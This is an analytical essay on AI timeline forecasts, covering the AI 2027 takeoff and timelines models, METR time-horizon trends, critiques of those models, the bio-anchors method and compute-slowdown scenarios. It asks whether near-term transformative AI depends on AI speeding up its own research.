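The definitions also require many fast agents. A company with a superhuman coder can use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each 30 times as fast as its best human coder. "Vastly better" means that the AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

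The speed-ups apply only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that growth in training compute accounts for about half of current AI progress, so if compute kept growing, a fivefold speed-up would make overall progress about three times as fast.

At this forecast's median, the step from coder to researcher would take four years of human work. AI's speedup rises smoothly from 5-fold to 25-fold over that work, so the step takes about five months. The next step shrinks from 19 years to under four months, and the last from 95 years to about two months. Together, the three steps would take 118 years without AI's help but take less than a year with it, so after the first milestone the forecast depends almost completely on the feedback.

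Kokotajlo and Lifland say their speed-ups are guesses. A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times as fast, but experiments would still take time to run, and people would still decide what to try. Faster coding could save compute by letting a company put all its chips behind its most important project, run smaller experiments, or catch bugs before an experiment starts. Multiplying their guesses for these savings gave a speed-up of 5.8, and they settled on 5.

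The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They preferred two estimates, 26 and 24, based partly on surveys of eight and five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Because the method overshot so badly at the second milestone, it only weakly supports the figure of 5 at the first. They count this as a reason to lower the 5, but left it unchanged.

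### Where the takeoff forecast has a threshold

In the calculation, the speed-up rises continuously from one milestone to the next, so reaching a milestone doesn't trigger a sudden change. The closest thing to a jump is the 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland include this chance because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI.

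The threshold is a return to research of one, as in Jones's model. Here the return is the number of times the value of AI's research labour doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at about 4. Davidson estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2, but they think his method misses new abilities that older algorithms couldn't have reached with any realistic amount of compute. They also answer objections from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect the return to be near or below one after allowing for compute and data, and expect any explosion to end before efficiency rises tenfold.

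The figure of 4 comes from a guess about the gap between ordinary and excellent researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that building an AI as good as the company's median researcher takes a total of 10 years' research, and that matching its best researcher takes 5 more, a 1.5-fold increase in total effort. The step to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so total effort must grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds the 19 years shown in the table.

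If matching the best researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, total effort would have doubled by then, and the next step would require it to double twice more. That step would take 60 years of human research instead of 19. With the same speed-ups, AI would complete it in about 11 months instead of under four. Nobody has measured the size of this step, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for how long humans alone would need runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

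### How much help comes before the first milestone?

The other forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, using two methods. The simpler one extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In early 2025 the horizon was 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years. That is about 16 doublings, which would take six years at his estimate of 4.5 months each, plus about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough.

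AI 2027's more complex method starts when AI has mastered RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. It then adds time for skills that the tasks don't test, such as working in a huge codebase or without a score to check against. Lifland's median estimates for these additions total about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress.

In both methods, AI brings the superhuman coder sooner by helping with the research that leads to it. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster. He expected algorithms to improve 5 to 60 per cent faster than in 2024 by the time AI mastered RE-Bench. For the point when the superhuman coder arrives, his median estimate was that progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and Lifland's was 8.5 times.

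An error in the code overstated the speed-up from AI between its starting and final values. If the speed-up starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, it should have been about 1.9 at the halfway point, but the code produced 3.1. The error made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

A rough calculation shows how much AI's early help matters in the time-horizon method. With Lifland's median values and a steady doubling time, the original model predicts a superhuman coder in September 2028. If AI never helps more than it did in 2024, the date moves to mid-2031 at the earliest. In the version where each doubling is faster than the last, it moves from January 2027 to about mid-2028. Removing the extra help therefore delays the original model's date by one and a half to three years. With the coding error corrected, the delay is between one year and a little over two.

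Even in April 2025, the forecasters' overall medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder were later than the scenario's date of 2027. Jurkovic's was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and that of forecasters from FutureSearch, a company that worked on the project, was 2033. One of the FutureSearch forecasters' reasons, given in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, is that even a single project leaves a lot to work out, including which approach to try first and how a team of agents should divide the work. The models made 2027 one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but that doesn't mean one would probably exist by then.

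### titotal's objection

In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. It mainly criticised the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Lifland gave this a 45 per cent chance and Jurkovic 40 per cent. In the simulations where this happens, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028. Starting from 15 minutes, the 16 doublings take about 37 months. Starting from less than one second, AI would need about ten more doublings, but they would add only five months, compared with nearly four years at a steady doubling time. The predicted date therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on how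 capable AI is at the start.

Lifland replied that someone who starts the curve at a much shorter time horizon should also think it less likely that growth is already faster than exponential. He and Jurkovic expected such growth for two reasons. METR's data showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months since 2019. Also, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

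The AI Futures Project later added a theoretical argument that the curve must eventually go to infinity, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the curve had begun to bend at 15 minutes, or that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time. Kokotajlo came to doubt that the faster trend since 2024 was evidence for such a curve. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and a more likely cause was the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which companies couldn't keep up for long.

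The forecasters conceded several of titotal's points. They agreed that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not represent their model's typical output well. They dropped one argument for faster-than-exponential growth that relied on the gap between public models and companies' internal ones. They also accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the more complex method, because its forecast fit poorly with the time-horizon trend.

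Lifland had also revised both methods in May 2025, and he credited another reader, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring the changes. The median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other method. In the time-horizon method, making faster-than-exponential growth less likely at short horizons added five months, and modelling the diminishing returns to research better added 13 months. The original version had implied that if AI doubled the pace of research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever.

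The curve's shape still mattered a lot. In December 2025, when Kokotajlo replaced the faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one and kept his other values, his date for automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the shorter doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030.

### Coding first, then judgement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. In later updates, the group describes this milestone as the point where a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That description allows human coders to still be useful, and it resembles Cotra's middle case, in which removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people. The model also adds TED-AI, the group's name for an AI that at least matches top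 human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The models use time horizons to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, adjusting for growth in compute and staff and for AI's own help. Once coding is automated, the company can run experiments much faster. It then runs short of compute for them, so further improvements in coding matter less and less.

From then on, progress depends mainly on what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with better taste gets more from each experiment, so taste can make up for a shortage of chips. The superhuman AI researcher arrives when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. This model doesn't switch formulas at any milestone either.

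Its threshold is the "taste-only singularity". Suppose AI has taken over all the research, and neither compute nor coding improves any further. Better taste leads to better algorithms, and better algorithms produce AI with better taste. If that loop is strong enough, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes less time than the last. Its strength depends on three things:

- how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than the median ones do
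- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

With Lifland's median values, the loop is below the threshold at which taste alone would make each doubling faster than the last. Each would instead take 20 per cent longer. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as much as in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, where each took about 70 per cent as long as the one before. A takeoff below the threshold can still continue because in this model, unlike the earlier one, the company can keep adding chips.

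The new model also gives AI less influence before the coding milestone. With parameters at their median values, the predicted date for a superhuman coder, as AI 2027 defined it, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI's smaller influence accounts for about two of those five years. The new model allows for diminishing returns to research and assumes a smaller speed-up from AIs that aren't yet superhuman coders. About half of the reduction in that speed-up comes from correcting the coding error. Slower growth in chips and staff added another year, as did counting the compute that experiments need. Changes to other estimates added the remaining year.

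### Months or years?

Lifland's version of the model gives a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent in his overall forecast because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Fast takeoffs are less likely in this model than in the AI 2027 forecast, mostly because it assumes that AI's research taste improves more slowly. The group estimated that rate of improvement from how quickly AI has moved through the human range of skill on other measures, but that pace may not be a good guide to how quickly AI's judgement about experiments will improve.

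The forecasters' values for this parameter still differ. In August 2026 Lifland raised his median from 2.1 to 2.3, Brendan Halstead used 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept 3. Lifland's change and Halstead's figure both drew on an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in the preliminary results. But the evaluation used tasks with verifiable answers, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed at judging open-ended projects.

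Training time also affects the length of takeoff. Until August 2026, the model let improvements in algorithms take effect without waiting for the company to train a new AI. Adding that delay, which Ord calls generation time, made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the model omits other such delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he made the step from automated coder to TED-AI last at least six months.

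Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the model. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent have a stronger taste loop than AI 2027 assumed, compared with 17 per cent of all simulations. This is partly because the group assumed that coding and taste improve quickly in the same simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link between early arrival and fast takeoff was real, since a later takeoff would start with far more chips.

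### Catching up with the scenario

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been doubling faster than they expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

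By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to depend less on time horizons, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the growth of AI company revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates the uplift that AI gives software engineers at AI companies.

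The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median values were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

Small changes to these inputs move the date substantially. Anthropic's staff survey put the uplift at 4, and the group calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from its surveys. With those values, the automated coder arrives around May 2027. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that starting uplift and his doubling time, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030.

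Kokotajlo estimated the date in three ways and got nearly the same answer each time, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs to all three estimates. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but that it may have been biased without noticing.

The AI Futures Project also compared AI 2027 with actual events. In April it estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. AI's effect on software research, the feedback that drives the scenario's ending, was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were, partly because the group had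 lowered its estimate of how large that effect was in 2025.

The August update brought the forecasts only slightly closer. A reader commenting on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noticed that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was now less than two and a half years away, while the gap between his forecast and Lifland's hadn't narrowed. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. By then the two had been using the same model for about eight months.

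### After METR's report

METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, changed the assessment of the measure that had lagged. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In the update, all of them expected one in 2027.

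This change is bigger than it looks from the dates alone, because a superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. But the definition of a superhuman researcher has also become easier to meet. AI 2027 required agents 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human researchers, while the November definition was roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

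| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff forecast, April 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | Superhuman coder in March 2027, no growth in training compute |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | No catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or major supply disruption |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear whether it allowed for a deliberate slowdown |
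| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Unclear whether it allowed for a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| All forecasters, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The November revision keeps the uncertainty in METR's assessment, which allows for a speed-up of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that METR's published report "is missing too much". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but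 said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The November date also depends on development not slowing down on a large scale. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is a small example of such a slowdown. If companies or governments hold development back for much longer than that, 2027 could pass without a superhuman researcher even if the model's account of the feedback is correct.

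## Does the case for near-term transformative AI survive without the feedback?

The AI 2027 forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development, because in them human researchers alone would take more than a century to complete the last steps to superintelligence. Transformative AI is a lower bar, which an AI might clear by doing most office work more cheaply than people. Companies could perhaps build such an AI just by buying more chips every year while human researchers kept finding better methods. A forecaster who argues this has to show that both trends will last long enough to produce transformative AI, and that neither is itself a result of AI speeding up AI development.

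### Counting calculations

Ajeya Cotra made an early version of this case in 2020, in a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 calculations. Cotra estimated how many calculations it would take to train a transformative model, and how quickly companies were approaching that number. Her forecast did not include any effect of AI helping with AI research.

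She estimated the requirement from comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain. The highest was an estimate of all the computing that animal brains have done during evolution. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90 per cent of the weight across the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Her median date was in the early 2050s, but in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

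Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes Cotra's late date mostly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data showed 10.7-fold growth, with compute itself growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms adding a threefold yearly gain. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year. She took that figure mainly from one study of image classifiers, lowered it to be cautious, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on it than on any other input.

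The blog post puts the gap Cotra had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in less than 12, or by about 2032 counting from 2020. This calculation is cruder than Cotra's model and assumes that growth never slows, but it includes no explicit feedback. The blog post also reports a recalculation by John Crox that gives 2030. Crox used Davidson's model, which includes AI's help with research, so his date is weaker support for a case without feedback.

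Even with the growth rate corrected, the target may still be wrong. Yudkowsky thought we could learn very little from comparisons with brains about what an AI would need, and he expected a new approach to make the calculation obsolete. None has appeared so far, and progress has mostly followed the growth in effective compute. But nobody can check the anchors until someone builds a transformative AI. The episode also shows how much one neglected number can matter, since Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

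### From 16 hours to a month

Forecasters can avoid guessing at the brain's requirements by extending a trend in what AI can already do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

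Suppose the horizon was 16 hours at that point. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.4 doublings. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently about every four months.

| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait if each takes 4 months | Wait if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
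| A year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

AI would then manage month-long tasks between July 2027 and May 2028, and year-long tasks between September 2028 and June 2030.

The calculation assumes that every doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 26 AIs and 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

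This doesn't seem to explain why horizons have grown so fast lately. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Horizons doubled about every six months during the rise from 4 to 40 minutes, which was mostly in the easy range, but about every three and a half months during the rise to 12 hours, which was outside it. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would mean a doubling time of under five months. These data can't show whether doublings get harder for tasks longer than any METR has used.

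### What the hours leave out

AI with a long time horizon may not do much for the economy. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project beforehand and so take longer than an experienced employee would. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

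How much this matters depends on whether AI is only behind in other kinds of work or is also improving more slowly there. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 100-fold lag in a field would delay the forecast but not refute it. AI's horizon there would be about ten minutes instead of 16 hours, a gap of 6.6 doublings, so month-long tasks would arrive in late 2029 at the faster rate and early 2032 at the slower one.

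The same reasoning weakens one common criticism. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If these people took twice as long as they should have, every horizon is overstated by a factor of two, and the forecast slips by one doubling time, or four to seven months. Witkin's complaint that the tasks are unrealistic is more serious. They rarely involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes, for example, and nobody knows whether AI improves as quickly at work that does.

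Some evidence suggests that the case doesn't survive without the feedback. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizon in OpenAI's work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in AI 2027 or in extrapolations of METR's chart. Four months is a short period, and employees may give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. But if the gap keeps widening, we can infer little about ordinary jobs from the dates in the table.

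METR has also tried to test messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its newest results on public models, which include longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could have a month-long time horizon in software and still lack the judgement that much well-paid work requires.

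### How much AI help is already in the trend?

A recent trend can include the effects of feedback even if the forecaster's formula leaves feedback out. METR thinks AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution was growing. A four-month doubling time measured in 2026 may therefore reflect a good deal of help from AI.

The seven-month rate is safer to use because most of the data behind it comes from years when AI probably contributed little to research. It puts month-long tasks 24 months away, which is the closest thing to a forecast without feedback. Even if AI's help explained the whole difference between the two rates, losing that help would delay month-long tasks by ten months.

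It probably explains less than that. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, like Kokotajlo, attributes much of the faster pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, and it predicted a return to the old rate in 2026 or 2027. It also included a guess that AI would roughly double the pace of research inside companies when horizons reached about six months, which it predicted for early 2028 if the fast trend continued. METR's central figures already imply a speed-up of about 1.6 times at Anthropic in October 2026, so AI has become useful to researchers sooner than that guess suggested.

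Even the old rate of progress may not be safe to assume. If ideas keep getting harder to find, progress might stay steady only because AI helps more each year, as Naam has argued. The defensible claim is therefore that near-term transformative AI doesn't require feedback strong enough to sustain itself. If AI contributed nothing to progress, human researchers and chips would have to make up the difference, and we can't tell from the trend whether they would.

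### When compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made a forecast that rules out the research feedback by assumption. In their main model, a longer time horizon comes from more training compute or better algorithms, and the only input to better algorithms is compute for experiments. Extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. After a short adjustment, the model reduces to

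growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 per cent more training compute. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, as in Jones's model, but with experiments as the input. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. In this model, that means everything in front of the last term is constant, so the horizon grows half as fast if compute does.

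As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which kept the algorithms nearly the same. The horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat in the largest models. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

OpenAI's spending projections showed compute growing at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require would come after compute growth slows.

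Models have improved faster since then, so a slowdown would delay the nearer milestone less. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, horizons would reach month-long tasks by May 2028 even if they doubled only every seven months. That is roughly when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. If growth in compute then halved, so that horizons doubled every 14 months, year-long tasks would arrive in mid-2032 instead of mid-2030.

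The rule that horizons grow in proportion to compute also failed around 2024, when horizons began to double about twice as fast even though, according to *METR Time Horizons*, compute costs weren't growing any faster than before. Reinforcement learning let companies get more from the compute they had. That could happen again, but forecasters can't predict when.

Compute can't keep growing at this rate for very long. A company that spends $10 billion on chips one year and triples its spending every year would spend $810 billion in the fifth year. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that continued scaling will cost trillions of dollars after 2030. Cunningham and colleagues also identify a political obstacle, citing a report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

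This is why some people at AI companies have described their forecasts as having two peaks. Either the current build-out produces human-level AI within a few years, or growth slows and the wait becomes much longer. A forecast of transformative AI before about 2030 can rely on chips and human researchers, unless the forecaster thinks it needs far more effective compute than they can provide by then. In that case, the forecast has to rely on the feedback or a new method, or the date has to be later. The feedback might also falter when growth slows, if AI researchers, like human ones, need ever more compute for their experiments.

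### Automating ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, with research playing a minor part.

They begin with how much research has contributed to past productivity growth. Output per hour in the United States grew about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development added about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public research about as much again, so research accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from workers having more machinery, buildings and other capital. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so a company selling AI workers has a far bigger market outside the laboratory.

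Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research first. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. The most important tasks involve handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. By the time AI can do all that, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs as well. They expect waves of automation to disrupt the labour market before AI has transformative effects, and call the result a "general automation explosion". They think economic growth might eventually be ten times as fast as today.

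The medical scientist is a poor guide to AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers and gets much of its feedback from programs. Anthropic's research has already sped up considerably without a comparable change in the wider economy. That isn't quite the order Erdil and Barnett predicted, though their prediction is about AI taking over research completely. The figures for past growth are more persuasive, but they concern where AI's value will come from, not when transformative AI will arrive. AI research could contribute little to output directly and still determine how soon AI can do ordinary jobs.

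The argument from broad automation doesn't by itself imply that transformative AI is imminent. Erdil's own median forecast, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), was about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. A forecast of a few years also depends on the trends in compute and capability continuing and carrying over to ordinary jobs.

Chips may not be the main constraint on such automation. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the current build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. It is less clear whether employers have work that those agents can do reliably.

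### Revenue that buys chips

Broad automation can bring better AI sooner even if people do all the research, because the revenue pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this economic loop is already running inside AI companies. It can run on one company's revenue, long before AI visibly affects national output.

Their model gives a condition for this loop to accelerate without automated research. Revenue pays for larger training runs and for experiments that help human researchers find better algorithms. Growth speeds up if a 1 per cent rise in the company's compute raises revenue by more than 1 per cent, adding the effects of both routes. If the total is exactly 1 per cent, growth is steady.

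The figures they cite allow a rough estimate. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year as well, effective compute has grown about ninefold a year, and revenue has grown roughly as its square root. Doubling the compute in a training run would then raise revenue about 1.4-fold, so the first route contributes about 0.5. The second route could contribute up to another 0.5 if only experiments limited human researchers, and less if their own time limits them too.

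On these figures, the economic loop could nearly pay for steady growth, but it wouldn't accelerate by itself. Even this is probably an overestimate, because revenue also rises when customers discover existing products. But any help from AI researchers would be additional, and a research loop and an economic loop could be self-sustaining together even if each is too weak alone. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring this combined condition as future work.

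The economic loop will probably be slower than the research loop, since data centres take longer to build than code takes to write. It is also less secure than it looks, because most of companies' spending has come from investors' money. Investors who expect a transformation can fund chips years before the revenue arrives, but if they lose confidence, compute growth could slow well before it reaches any physical limit.

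Companies don't necessarily put revenue first. Erdil and Barnett thought AI laboratories would earn more by automating ordinary office tasks than by building AI that does brilliant research. But in his introduction to Naam's September 2026 essay, Noah Smith quotes a post reporting that OpenAI's Noam Brown said AI able to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell.

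### Faster research, unchanged economy

The research feedback can arrive without transformative AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes narrow capabilities but not broad ones.

The effect on the economy then depends on how much each gain in efficiency still adds to broad capabilities. In a laboratory with a feedback strength of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 87 per cent as long as the last. If every doubling improves broad capabilities by the same percentage, progress in them accelerates too. If the improvement shrinks by more than about 13 per cent from one doubling to the next, that progress slows down even though the research keeps accelerating.

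That could happen if computers can check the work that improves algorithms, while broad capabilities depend on data that is scarce or slow to collect. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and finding new materials by computation, while progress in messier fields remains slow. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which would be useful but far short of an industrial revolution.

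The two kinds of capability may not stay separate for long. METR's tests suggest that AI still lacks some of the judgement that AI research requires. If the feedback stalls until AI acquires that judgement, the AI that restarts it may be good at many other jobs. A narrow system might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every kind of work. The strongest reason to expect a purely narrow acceleration is that people can supply the missing judgement in the meantime, as they do at Anthropic, though only a limited amount of it.

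Noah Smith comes closer to giving a date in the same introduction. He calls himself agnostic about whether an explosion will happen, but says that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way. This is a claim about ability, and an AI could look godlike in mathematics while most firms still found little use for it. But 2040 is a much easier date to defend than 2028. Even the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which assumes slower growth in compute and no research help from AI, has models reaching month-long software tasks by 2033. That leaves seven years for the rest of the economy to catch up.
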